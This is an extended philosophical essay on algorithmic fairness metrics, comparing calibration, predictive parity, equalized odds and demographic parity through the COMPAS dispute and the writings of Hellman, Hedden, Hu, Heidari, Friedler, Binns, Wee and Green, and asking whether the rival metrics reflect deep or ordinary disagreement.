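In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman objects to Northpointe's side of the argument. She imagines a medical test that doctors give to 100 Greens, 66 of them sick, and 100 Blues, 38 of them sick. A positive result is correct about three-quarters of the time for either group. But the test detects 91% of the sick Greens and only 42% of the sick Blues. It also clears 41% of the healthy Greens and 92% of the healthy Blues.

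A doctor uses the reliability of a positive result to decide what to believe about a patient. Predictive parity compares this reliability across groups, but Hellman argues that it is ill suited to measuring fairness, which usually concerns what we do. Error rates bear on action, and she describes comparing the two metrics as "comparing apples to oranges". If this were the whole dispute, it would rest on a misunderstanding, because the two metrics would be suited to different questions.

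But what officials believe affects what they do, and Long sets out how. Let TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the values of a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative. An official who wants the best expected result should detain people whose chance of rearrest is above

p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

If correct decisions count as 0, a needless detention as −4 and a mistaken release as −1, the threshold for detention is an 80% chance of rearrest. Now suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. Detention then has a 20% chance of being needless for a white defendant and a 40% chance for a black one, so the judge has in effect set a lower bar for detaining black people.

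A false belief about a score can lead to unfair treatment, and Hellman's distinction does not rule this out. Long's argument also depends on a premise that Hellman accepts, that officials should weigh the two kinds of error in the same way for every group.

Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as a sign of unfairness, not as unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates. The ratio is about 6.5 to 1 for the Greens and 1 to 7 for the Blues, so one might suspect that the test's designer worried far more about missing sick Greens than sick Blues. The philosophers Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they also treat such a difference as prima facie evidence of unfairness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Hedden accepts that violations of the criteria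 he rejects may be evidence of unfairness, and Long calls unequal false positive rates a reason to scrutinise the decision process. People who disagree about what fairness is could therefore agree that ProPublica's findings called for an investigation.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen challenges supporters of calibration in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. He argues that we don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Suppose an employer interviews everyone with a first-class degree, and such a degree predicts good work more often for older applicants than for younger ones. Few people would accuse the employer of bias. He concludes that calibration isn't necessary for fairness, and that we should be open in principle to correcting unequal false positive rates after the fact.

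The comparison challenges anyone who wants one standard for people and machines, and Hedden says explicitly that the criteria apply to both. But it can also be used to challenge our view of ordinary fairness. The subtitle of Lippert-Rasmussen's *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* asks whether we should revise that view instead. Someone could say that the employer was unfair all along and that nobody had checked the figures. The premise about hiring is also open to doubt, since professional testing standards have long treated a difference in what a score predicts as bias. Where people feel sure that the employer did nothing wrong, the argument depends on that intuition.

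### Facts that nobody can know

Grant defends equalized odds against Hedden by revising the metric, rather than by insisting that the coin predictor was unfair. The usual version goes by what people later do, while Grant's goes by whether they qualified for better treatment at the time of the decision, for instance because their real risk was low. In Hedden's rooms, every coin's real chance is on its label, so the predictor classifies everyone correctly and satisfies Grant's version.

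A drawback of the revision is that an institution could violate Grant's criterion without any way of finding out, because it can't directly observe the facts about people that the criterion depends on. Grant accepts that fairness can depend on facts we can't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a problem he calls evidentiary unfairness, which is that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood may be unable to show the bank that she is different from her neighbours. Her score can be perfectly calibrated and still leave her worse off than an equally reliable borrower in a rich neighbourhood.

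Long thinks that a demand like Grant's confuses two situations. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to come, but have to leave 30 of them out. Fairness then requires a lottery that gives each of them the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. But if the organisers can only guess people's heights from the length of their strides, they can't give the short people equal chances, because they don't know who is short. They can only treat people fairly in light of the evidence.

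This crux was already present in the COMPAS dispute, when Northpointe objected that nobody knows in advance who will reoffend. People can still argue about it. For example, *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) tests equal protection, a principle about how the risk of mistakes should be shared out. It reports that the principle avoids many counterexamples to equal error rates but gives the wrong answer in some common situations, such as when the feature used for prediction is itself an effect of the protected characteristic. As a remedy, it proposes a new principle that takes causes into account.

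The two sides run out of reasons sooner in a variant from one of Hedden's footnotes. The coins now have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. The only way to calibrate the scores is to base them on the room. If fairness also forbids using group membership, the two requirements conflict. Hedden says he would be inclined to give up the ban on using group membership, but he doesn't argue for this. Grant points out that if the groups were races instead of rooms, calibration could require racial profiling. The coin case gives someone who is certain that racial profiling is wrong no reason to change their mind.

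Even so, the split over using race does not match the split over the metrics. Hellman, who doubts that predictive parity measures fairness, also wants to let algorithms use race, because doing so can make them more accurate and fairer. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones, and a program that doesn't use race can't adjust for that.

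### Young and old drivers

Hedden said what would refute a proposed criterion: a single case in which a predictor is fair but violates it. The philosopher Benjamin Eva applied the same test to calibration. Hu (2025), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, reproduces his example, in which an algorithm scores drivers for risk using only their credit scores:

| Age | Credit | Actual risk | Risk score |
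|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Good | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young | Bad | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old | Good | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old | Bad | 5% | 10% |

The algorithm isn't calibrated by age. Among drivers who score 5%, the young ones are riskier, and among drivers who score 10%, the old ones are. Eva argues that these errors offset each other. If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score, so he judges the algorithm fair to both.

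Hu doubts this because she thinks it is unfair to sort young drivers by something unrelated to their risk. She and Eva agree on the figures and on what a counterexample has to do, but disagree about whether this example is one. Hu explains Eva's intuition by noting that the algorithm in the example has nothing else to go on, whereas real algorithms have plenty of data and could probably find something that predicts risk for young drivers too.

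Eva's own criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. Hedden's coin predictor satisfies it, since the average score in each room is 0.5 and half the coins in each land heads. Eva supports the criterion with the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies with the example of airport screening, where everyone's bags go through the scanner even though some passengers pose a greater risk, and people regard this as the fair way to screen. Eva needs to answer this example, and he could say that a scanner makes no prediction about anybody.

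Other writers have tried to keep something of both metrics. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang 2023) proposes comparing matched people from each group who are alike in everything except the protected trait. If matching also removes the difference in base rates, it removes the source of the impossibility result. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) instead weakens calibration to a condition called Spanning. Spanning follows from calibration and keeps some of its useful properties, but an algorithm can satisfy both Spanning and equalized odds in nontrivial cases. Neither proposal would make much sense to someone who saw no value in one of the two metrics.

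Castro rejects both metrics because, he argues, they track only formal fairness (the equal and impartial application of rules), and a rule applied impartially can still be wrongfully biased. He imagines a school district that hires teachers from the colleges whose graduates have raised test scores most. If minority teachers tend to work in badly funded schools, where scores are hard to raise, the rule will count against the colleges they went to. Supporters of either metric would presumably recognize this as a problem.

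Beigang's proposal faces a harder objection, because people disagree about which applicants count as matched. Suppose a bank refuses a black applicant who earns less than a white applicant whom it accepts. On one view, the two don't match, because their incomes differ. On another, having a low income is part of what it is to be black in a society that subordinates black people, so matching on income would hide part of what we want to examine. Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue similarly that an algorithm that favours maths graduates is not blind to sex, since society steers men into maths and women away from it. Choosing an error rate can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what race and sex are. It comes closer to a clash of frameworks than any other dispute in this literature.

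### What does Emily's score mean?

Supporters of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, whatever their group. Hu argues that it does not, because each person belongs to many groups. In her example, everyone has a score of 8 and each of eight subgroups is the same size. These are their chances of having the predicted outcome:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
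| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the scores are calibrated by race and by age. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her chance is 80% if we think of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Deciding which group to use is the reference class problem, which goes back to the Victorian logician John Venn. Calibration within every possible group would solve it, but only a perfect predictor can achieve that, because we can always define a group made up of the people the predictor got wrong.

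A defender of calibration might instead claim only that when scores are calibrated by race, race makes no difference to what a score of 8 means. Hu's figures count against this too. Among 35-year-old women with an 8, the chance is 80% for black women and 60% for white women, so a judge who already knew a woman's age and sex would still learn something from her race.

Hu also argues that to know a score of 8 means the same for everyone, we would have to know the right reference class for each person. But if we could find that out, we could look up each person's probability directly and wouldn't need calibration to protect us.

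Hu argues from premises that Hedden and Eva accept. Hedden defended calibration on the ground that the same score should have the same evidential value whatever someone's group, and Hu argues that it often won't. She agrees with Eva that it is unfair to treat people as having different risks when their risks are similar, but denies that we can infer an individual's risk from a group's base rate. She accepts that calibration may have some other justification. Her argument doesn't affect Hedden's case against the other ten criteria, but it explains why calibration looked so good in his example, where each coin has its exact chance printed on it and nobody has to ask which group its owner belongs to.

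### People who argue for a living

Hu doubts that all these objections and replies "make contact". Eva writes about fairness to groups, Hedden about fairness to individuals in virtue of their group, Long about fair procedures, and Loi and Heitz about non-discrimination, yet they answer one another as if they shared a topic. Some apparent disagreements, such as Hedden's with Lazar and Stone, do shrink once one notices that the topics differ. But Hu's doubt doesn't describe Grant's reply to Hedden well, because Grant had to understand exactly why the coin case was a problem for equalized odds before changing the metric to avoid it.

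A more serious worry is that nearly all these people belong to one academic tradition. They accept that an invented counterexample can refute a proposed necessary condition. Hedden, Eva and Beigang published in the same journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Their willingness to answer one another may come from their training. Someone who thinks we can learn nothing about race in Florida from imaginary rooms is unlikely to write for that journal, so the literature may leave out the people who would be hardest to argue with.

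This limits what we can infer. Philosophers can argue about error rates, but that doesn't show that a judge, a software company and a defendant's family can, since they may not share a philosopher's habits. But it doesn't support the view that the metrics themselves come with closed standards of justification. If caring about false positive rates came with such a standard, Grant would have had no reason to revise equalized odds in response to an example about coins. Not all the arguments require training, either. Any student can see what Filbert is complaining about, and ProPublica's readers could say whether black defendants should face a higher bar for a cash grant.

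The training may explain the kind of revision that took place, since academics get credit for repairing a position and can always repair a definition a little further. Grant changed the definition of equalized odds, and Nielsen and Stewart weakened calibration, but these exchanges contain no clear case of someone giving up one metric for the other.

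## Do the rival metrics share an ideal of equality?

Philosophers who disagree about fairness metrics may be able to answer one another because they all want equality and differ only about what should be equal. Demographic parity equalizes the share of each group that gets a favourable decision, equalized odds equalizes error rates, and calibration equalizes what a given score means for each group. But several writers trace the metrics to opposite assumptions about the world. If neither evidence nor argument could bear on those assumptions, sharing the word "equality" would do little to reconcile the two sides.

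### Equality of what?

The economist Amartya Sen asked "Equality of What?" in a 1979 lecture and later argued that every major theory of how to organise a society demands equality of something. Utilitarians give everyone's happiness the same weight. Even Robert Nozick, who thought that taxing people to reduce inequality violated their rights, wanted everyone to have the same rights. Because people differ, equality of one thing usually means inequality of another. A wheelchair user with the same income as her neighbour can do less with it.

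Ronald Dworkin similarly read rival political theories as accounts of what it takes to treat people as equals, which need not mean giving them the same thing. If a parent has one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other uncomfortable, tossing a coin would not show equal concern for them.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) presents the metrics as rival answers to the question of what to equalize. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (2018), turned to equality after finding that theories of discrimination fit algorithms badly. Some philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or ill will, but a program has neither. Others think it is wrong to judge individuals by generalising about groups, but every statistical prediction does this,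 so on this view all such predictions would be wrong. Binns concluded that "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as "a placeholder term for a variety of normative egalitarian considerations".

People can give different considerations the same role, however, and Binns expects these considerations to vary with context. Most of us think it wrong to make people pass a test before they can vote, but not before they can fly a plane. Michael Walzer explained such differences by dividing social life into spheres, each with its own principle of distribution. Binns suggests that equality of opportunity may suit job interviews, while airport security may call for demographic parity.

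Binns describes the logics of these spheres as possibly incommensurable. That would make the logic of voting incommensurable with that of hiring, but two people could still agree about how to handle both. They would disagree only if they put the same decision, such as bail, in different spheres.

### One model, several metrics

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, went further and derived several metrics from a single model of equality of opportunity. The model, which comes from economics, divides whatever affects a person's prospects into circumstances (c), for which the person is not answerable, and effort (e), which covers everything for which they are. "Effort" is a loose label, since it can include talent. A policy satisfies the Rawlsian version of equality of opportunity if people with the same effort have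 the same prospects whatever their circumstances:

F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e), for all c, c′ and e

Here F gives the chance of ending up with each level of benefit u.

The economist John Roemer objected that circumstances also affect how much effort people make. He proposed comparing people by their rank within their own group. This leads to a luck egalitarian version, which opposes inequalities that come from bad luck instead of choice. Suppose we measure effort by years of education. Of two women, Alice has five years and Anna has three. Of two men, Ben has seven and Bob has five. On the Rawlsian version, Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob, because they have the same amount of education. On the luck egalitarian version, she should have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education in their group.

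To apply this to algorithms, Heidari and colleagues define the benefit as u = a − d, where a is what a person actually gets and d is what they deserve given what they are answerable for. Let Y be the real outcome and Ŷ the prediction, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Each metric then follows from a different choice of a and d:

| Metric | What a person deserves (d) | What a person gets (a) |
|---|---|---|
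| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | Ŷ |
| Equalized odds | Y | Ŷ |
| Predictive parity (for good and bad predictions alike) | Ŷ | Y |

A bank's loan decisions can illustrate equalized odds. All borrowers who would repay deserve a loan, so d = 1. Those who get one have u = 0, and those the bank turns down have u = −1. Prospects are equal only if reliable borrowers in each group have the same chance of being refused. The same reasoning applies to borrowers who would default, and the two conditions together are equalized odds. Under demographic parity, everyone deserves the same, so there is no reason to treat reliable borrowers separately, and the bank must approve the same share of each group. The same reasoning gives predictive parity when Y and Ŷ are swapped.

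On this account, supporters of equalized odds and of predictive parity disagree about a familiar moral question, whether people are accountable for what they do or for the risk they pose. Heidari and colleagues point out that the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, although most never crash, because we think luck largely determines which ones do.

The derivation of predictive parity also requires that the real outcome, not the prediction, benefits or harms the person. Heidari and colleagues give the example of an online course that tells students whether they are likely to pass an oral exam. Anyone who fails has to wait a year to try again, but a discouraging forecast does no harm in itself. A COMPAS score is different, because a high score can lead a judge to detain the defendant. The shared model is therefore not neutral between the two sides in Broward County. Northpointe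 would need some other argument for its metric, such as Long's argument that a misleading score makes judges set a lower bar for detaining one group.

Heidari and colleagues read the impossibility results as contradictions between "irreconcilable moral assumptions". These assumptions contradict each other because they are answers to the same question, about what people deserve, so the conflict is within one debate rather than between frameworks. They add that usually at most one of the assumptions is acceptable in a given context, so there is often no moral need to satisfy both metrics.

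The fact that all these metrics fit the model is less impressive because many other metrics would fit it too. If everyone deserves the same and the "benefit" is having a long surname, the model yields a metric that requires surnames to be equally long in both groups. Heidari and colleagues fit equal accuracy into the model by treating the size of the error as the benefit, but they object that this counts an undeserved gain the same as an undeserved loss. The substantive question is which choices of a and d people can defend. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, use a later version of the model that replaces effort with "deservingness", which can depend on needs or rights as well as merit. They acknowledge that it does not resolve disagreements about which factors belong in which part of the model.

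Pluralists about fairness metrics see a metric as a tool for checking whether an institution follows the egalitarian principle that matters in its situation, so they conclude that no metric is right everywhere. On their view, people can back the same metric for different reasons. One person may want reliable borrowers to have equal chances of a loan because lending to them does the most good, and another because turning them away is disrespectful. People who share basic moral principles can also disagree about the facts, about which principle applies, or about how well a metric tracks it. Pluralism does not settle the COMPAS dispute, though, because both sides were talking about the same courts.

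### Two hundred applicants

Assumptions about data pose a more serious threat to common ground. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the "construct space", the qualities that a decision should be based on, from the "observed space", the records that stand in for them. A college may want determined students, but it can't observe determination and has to use something like a questionnaire.

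"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" describes two assumptions about how people's records relate to their real qualities. "What you see is what you get" means that the records preserve the real differences between people, apart from a small error. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real qualities, so a large gap between the groups' records must be a distortion.

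Suppose a college has 80 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In the advantaged group, 20 people score 1350 on the entrance exam, 20 score 1400, and so on in steps of 50 up to 1550. The other group's scores follow the same pattern but are 100 points lower, from 1250 to 1450.

| | What you see is what you get | We're all equal |
|---|---|---|
| What the college does with the scores | Uses them as they are | Adds 100 points for the disadvantaged group |
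| Lowest exam score admitted, advantaged group | 1450 | 1500 |
| Lowest exam score admitted, disadvantaged group | 1450 | 1400 |
| Places for the advantaged group | 60 | 40 |
| Places for the disadvantaged group | 20 | 40 |

The adjustment takes places from 20 advantaged applicants who scored 1450 and gives them to 20 disadvantaged applicants who scored 1400. An applicant who lost her place might complain that it went to someone with a lower score. If the college is right to count a disadvantaged applicant's 1400 as 1500, she was the weaker candidate, but if it is wrong, she was treated unfairly.

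Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, uses a similar adjustment to argue that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. A college that adds the 100 points can claim to treat similar individuals similarly, because it counts a 1400 from one group as similar to a 1500 from the other. It also satisfies demographic parity, since it admits 40% of each group. A college that uses the unadjusted scores can also claim individual fairness, under a different measure of similarity, and can adopt calibration as its group metric. Binns argues that the colleges disagree about what caused the score gap, and that each can express its view through either kind of metric.

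The 200 scores are the same in both columns, so we cannot tell from them which college is right. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) observes that the two assumptions contradict each other when recorded outcomes differ between groups. But both can be false. If half of the 100-point gap is real, the college should add only 50 points. That would leave 40 people tied for the last 20 places, and a lottery among them would give the advantaged group 50 places in all and the disadvantaged group 30, on average. Friedler and colleagues allow for such mixtures, since biased records can exaggerate a real difference.

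### Fact or stipulation?

Friedler and colleagues read "We're all equal" both as a claim about the facts and as a moral rule. On the factual reading, the groups have the same qualities. On the moral reading, any differences between them come from things outside people's control, such as bad local schools, and the college should decide as if those differences didn't exist. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. The distinction still matters to whether two people share a standard, because evidence could refute the factual claim but not the moral rule.

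The factual claim is hard but possible to test. The college could compare its students' later grades. If students from the disadvantaged group who scored 1400 do as well as other students who scored 1500, the adjustment looks right. Researchers can also examine the exam itself. Friedler and colleagues cite a study that found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, worked differently for African Americans.

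Each check relies on some other record that may be distorted too. Racism or sexism at the college could lower students' grades, as Binns notes. Studies of exam questions usually compare people with the same total score, so they would miss a bias that affected every question equally. Still, different records are unlikely to be wrong in exactly the same way, so someone who believes the gap is an illusion should lose confidence if it shows up in several independent checks.

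No exam result could refute the moral rule that people should not lose out because of bad schools, but the rule applies only if the schools caused the gap. One way to find out which reading a person holds is to ask what they would do if a perfect exam showed that the gap in preparation was real. Someone who had been making a factual claim would drop the adjustment, while someone following the moral rule would keep it unless the gap came from people's own choices.

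Colleges also stipulate which quality to look for in applicants, so they could agree about every fact and still admit different people. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that wants applicants who are able and hard-working now, one that wants those with the most potential at birth, and one that wants to act as a social equalizer.

A stipulated moral assumption would support incommensurability only if neither side could give the other a reason to change it. I think few people hold either assumption so rigidly.

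Defenders of unadjusted scores would probably let an applicant who took the exam with a fever retake it, so they already make allowance for some circumstances. Defenders of the adjustment would probably not add 100 points to the score of a trainee pilot who went to a bad flying school. Each side accepts the kind of consideration the other relies on, and they disagree about how far it extends.

### Does each metric come with its own theory?

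ProPublica and Northpointe both took the arrest records at face value, so we can't simply assign "what you see is what you get" to Northpointe and "we're all equal" to ProPublica. Binns comes close to doing so, linking equal calibration to the assumption that differences between groups are harmless and equal false positive rates to the assumption of structural bias. Someone who believed that both groups really reoffend equally often would have to reject the base rates in the Broward table. For that person, the impossibility results would not apply to real reoffending, because they depend on unequal base rates.

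Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that the metrics rest on "distinct normative theories". On Kong's reading, ProPublica believed that society must distribute burdens equally, and Northpointe that people with similar scores should get similar treatment. Kong also sets out three views of equality of opportunity from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, which pairs each view with a metric. If every metric had its own theory, writers who looked for the theories should find the same ones, but they do not:

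| Metric | Heidari and colleagues | Binns | Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone deserves the same | Gaps between groups come from unjust structures | People of equal ability and ambition should be able to do equally well in life |
| Equalized odds | People with the same outcome deserve the same | Gaps come from unjust structures | Decision-makers should discount the effects of past injustice |
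| Calibration or predictive parity | People with the same prediction deserve the same | Gaps come from choice or another harmless cause | People with similar qualifications should have similar chances |

Heidari and colleagues derive predictive parity from luck egalitarianism, one of the most demanding kinds of equality, while the textbook pairs calibration with meritocracy, one of the least demanding. This is partly because predictive parity is only loosely luck egalitarian. A yes-or-no prediction leaves only two ranks, so comparing people by rank becomes comparing them by prediction, and nobody gets the correction that Alice got for being a woman with less access to education. The two accounts of equalized odds are even harder to reconcile, because in one its supporters treat recorded outcomes as a measure of what people deserve, and in the other they correct for the injustice behind those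 outcomes.

This is good evidence that people can reach the same metric from different theories. We can therefore infer little about someone's framework from their support for equalized odds.

### Is "equality" too thin?

Every group metric requires some number to be the same for each group, so finding equality in all of them does little to show that they share an ideal. Almost any rule equalizes something, and even a caste system can treat everyone within a caste alike. If the two sides shared only this, equality would be just a wider category, like "democracy" in Brun's example.

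Dworkin's idea of equal concern has more content, because it rules out counting some people's interests for less. Equality of opportunity also does. Jain and colleagues retell a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society that gives all its wealth to warriors and chooses them by a contest at the age of sixteen. Anyone may enter, but warriors' children have a large advantage because they are better fed and trained. A defender of the contest can say that everyone faces the same test, and a critic can say that the hungry children never had an equal chance. Both appeal to equality of opportunity, so the defender can't just repeat that the test is the same, and has to explain why a well-fed child deserves to win or why hunger is not the selectors' concern.

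Kong thinks that most work on algorithmic fairness leaves out part of the ideal of equality, because it deals only with how to distribute benefits and burdens. Kong argues that people should also relate to one another as equals, and wants to combine this with equal distribution. For example, translation programs have often translated "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and then back into English as "He is a doctor". Nobody loses a loan or a job directly because of that sentence, but it reinforces the idea that women belong in lower positions. Someone who accepted Kong's argument would have more to check than error rates, but could still care about error rates for the same reasons as before.

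Appealing to a shared premise of equality would not help persuade a libertarian to adopt a metric. Heidari and colleagues describe a libertarian conception of equal opportunity under which a business may use any algorithm it likes, even one that takes race into account, as long as it violates nobody's rights. A lender who believes this can say that all borrowers are equally free to go elsewhere, and Sen would count that as a demand for equality. But that kind of equality gives the lender no reason to compare groups. Northpointe, however, defended COMPAS by comparing black and white defendants, and never made the libertarian argument.

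## Who rejects the question that the metrics answer?

The debate over fairness metrics rests on shared assumptions, for example that it is legitimate for courts to act on predictions. Many critics of the metrics deny one of these assumptions and so reject the question the metrics answer. These critics are the most likely to be working in a different framework.

However, someone can understand a question and still reject it. If a gunner asks a pacifist which of two shells is more humane, she may answer that nobody should fire either. She knows what "humane" means and could probably say which shell causes less pain. The gunner can ask for her reasons and reply to them, which he could not do if she didn't understand the word.

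The critics of fairness metrics are in the pacifist's position, and some of them helped build the field. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) objected that computer scientists make their remedies ineffective, and sometimes dangerous, by abstracting fairness from its social context. Two of the five, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had also written the paper that contrasted "what you see is what you get" with "we're all equal". These critics know what a false positive rate is, but they may not share a standard of justification with those who defend the metrics.

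### When is a disagreement about fairness deep?

The philosopher Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, argues that deep disagreements are about what it means to reason well. Accounts based on hinge commitments tend to assume that people reason in much the same way from different starting points. Wee thinks that the reasoning itself can differ, because people reason with concepts and can build the same concept around different central cases, which he calls paradigms. He calls a concept basic if reasoning depends on it. Evidence is his example from reasoning about facts, and fairness his example from reasoning about what to do. Basic concepts have four features:

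1. They are indispensable. People can hardly think about what they owe one another without some idea of fairness. They could manage without an idea of transparency, which arguably makes sense only where there are certain institutions.
2. They are unjustifiable. Nobody can prove a concept of fairness correct from outside, because the proof would already rely on some concept of fairness.
3. They are broad. Fairness involves equality, rights and dignity, among other things, so two people can clash over part of it and agree about much of the rest.
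4. They are indeterminate. Nothing settles in advance how the parts should be ranked or where the concept stops.

Wee applies this to affirmative action, the case Fogelin used. A policymaker thinks of fairness mainly as equality of opportunity, based on equal rights for individuals. She accepts modest help for disadvantaged groups but opposes quotas for universities and boardrooms. A politician wants the law to promote equality of outcome because of a long history of oppression. If the politician says that equal opportunity is the ideal but society has not reached it yet, the two may differ only about strategy. If she says that equal opportunity is always a tool the powerful use to entrench inequality, they probably have a deep disagreement.

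Two frameworks for fairness are incommensurable if one side systematically excludes the other's paradigm. People who only weigh the same considerations differently have an ordinary disagreement, however long it lasts.

| Subject | Ordinary disagreement | Deep disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Two scientists differ over how much individual cases should count beside statistical trials | A sceptic takes a child who showed signs of autism soon after a jab as the model of evidence, and dismisses the statistics |
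| Quotas | The politician wants quotas at universities as an exception to equal opportunity | The politician sees equal opportunity, in the cases that matter most, as a means of keeping privilege |
| Transparency | Two people who agree about fairness differ over the best way to open up government | Democracy activists and a totalitarian regime differ over what is fair in public life |

A deep disagreement should also extend to other topics. Someone who rejects vaccine statistics will probably distrust other statistics too, and will explain them away by supposing scientists are dishonest. But Wee does not expect the two sides to disagree about everything. The politician in his example need not want quotas for buying houses, and nobody who looks at a history of oppression will call it fair. This overlap lets him say the two sides are still disagreeing, since both are trying to order the same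 part of life.

Wee thinks that people can resolve even these disagreements rationally, though seldom by exchanging arguments. The policymaker might change her mind after studying oppression in her country at length and meeting its victims. The politician might change hers after facing repeated questions from people who lost places because of quotas. Each would come to see that her concept leaves out a need that matters. She learned that concept in a community and shares it with others, so she can't decide to replace it, and the change will usually be slow.

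This is a believable description of how people change their minds, but it makes the disagreement look shallower than the second feature implied. If the victims' testimony can move both women, they already agree that harming people counts against a policy. Wee also says that there are no criteria fixed in advance for recognising that a concept is inadequate. He then has some trouble explaining why the policymaker has learned something and a recruit who changes his values after moving in with a sect has not. He answers that moral concepts must serve needs that nobody has to justify, such as food, shelter and company. That may rule out the sect, but it won't settle the choice between two fairness metrics.

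By this test, the original COMPAS dispute was ordinary, since Northpointe later advertised equal error rates as a strength of its product. The critics are harder to classify, partly because the test does not depend on why someone excludes a paradigm. The politician's claim about equal opportunity is partly factual. The policymaker could look for places where open competition broke up an old elite, and the politician might care about what she found. An exclusion that rests on such evidence is the conclusion of an argument that people can reopen.

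### Can one decision be fair on its own?

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, rejects the assumption that we can judge a decision's fairness without considering what comes before and after it. He calls the usual method formal algorithmic fairness because it is limited to an algorithm's inputs and outputs.

Green's main argument concerns a hypothetical tool that predicts every rearrest in Broward County correctly. It would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration. It would also flag 51% of black defendants and 39% of white ones, so judges who followed it would detain black defendants more often. Green argues that much of the gap in reoffending comes from past and present discrimination, so using the tool would appear fair but would punish black communities for conditions that others had unjustly imposed on them.

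One metric, demographic parity, does reflect this complaint. Hardt and colleagues had rejected it because it rules out even a perfect predictor, and Green draws the opposite lesson from the same fact. But demographic parity would not satisfy Green either, because it too adjusts the decision and leaves everything around it unchanged.

He borrows his alternative from egalitarian writers who faced similar dilemmas. The legal scholar Martha Minow, for instance, observed that treating everyone alike can freeze the effects of past differences in place, while special treatment can stigmatise the people who receive it. The way out is to change the circumstances that force the choice. Green would do this on both sides of the decision:

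- Before it, governments could reduce the difference in risk itself, through better access to education, welfare and housing, and by decriminalising behaviour that lawmakers had made criminal in order to subjugate minorities.
- After it, courts could make a high score less harmful, by detaining fewer people or by answering high risk with support instead of jail.

The impossibility results would still be true, but they would matter less. Equal reoffending rates are one of the theorem's exceptions, and Long and other defenders had already accepted that the harm of an error depends on its consequences.

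Several of Green's premises should also matter to someone who cares mainly about public safety, including a defender of COMPAS who disputes them. Green reports that some jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without seeing a rise in reoffending. He also cites research that detention prevents crime in the short term but makes people more likely to offend later, with no net effect.

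Northpointe's reply to the charge of bias was that unequal error rates are natural when groups "happen to have different distributions of scores". Green objects to the word "happen" because it treats the result of oppression as an accident. Other defenders, including Jon Kleinberg in later work with other co-authors, argue that algorithms help reformers because they "let us precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals". A practical reply is that a judge with thirty defendants to see on Monday cannot wait for better schools. Until the schools improve, some errors will fall on one group more than the other, and the judge needs to know which errors to avoid.

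Green's procedure allows for this reply. People first ask whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both questions is no, they can use the usual formal methods, so by Wee's test he does not systematically exclude the metrics. But he expects the answer to be yes in many high-stakes decisions, which are the cases where most people want a metric. His disagreement with the metrics' defenders is therefore ordinary in principle, though it could easily seem deeper in a high-stakes setting such as a bail court.

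Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, had earlier rejected the assumptions that fairness has a general definition, as a procedure or a statistic, that works in every field, and that a system which satisfies this definition is therefore fair. Their remark about mistaking the map for the territory is part of this argument. They worried that engineers who heard that fairness was "impossible" would take this as permission to stop thinking and treat every choice as equally legitimate.

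They also show how using a metric can change the aims of a decision without anyone noticing. When sentencing, judges are supposed to weigh deterrence, rehabilitation, just punishment and the need to confine offenders to prevent further crimes. Only the last of these has been measured in a form that suits machine learning, using data on reoffending. A risk score may therefore lead judges to give it more weight, even though no legislature voted for the change.

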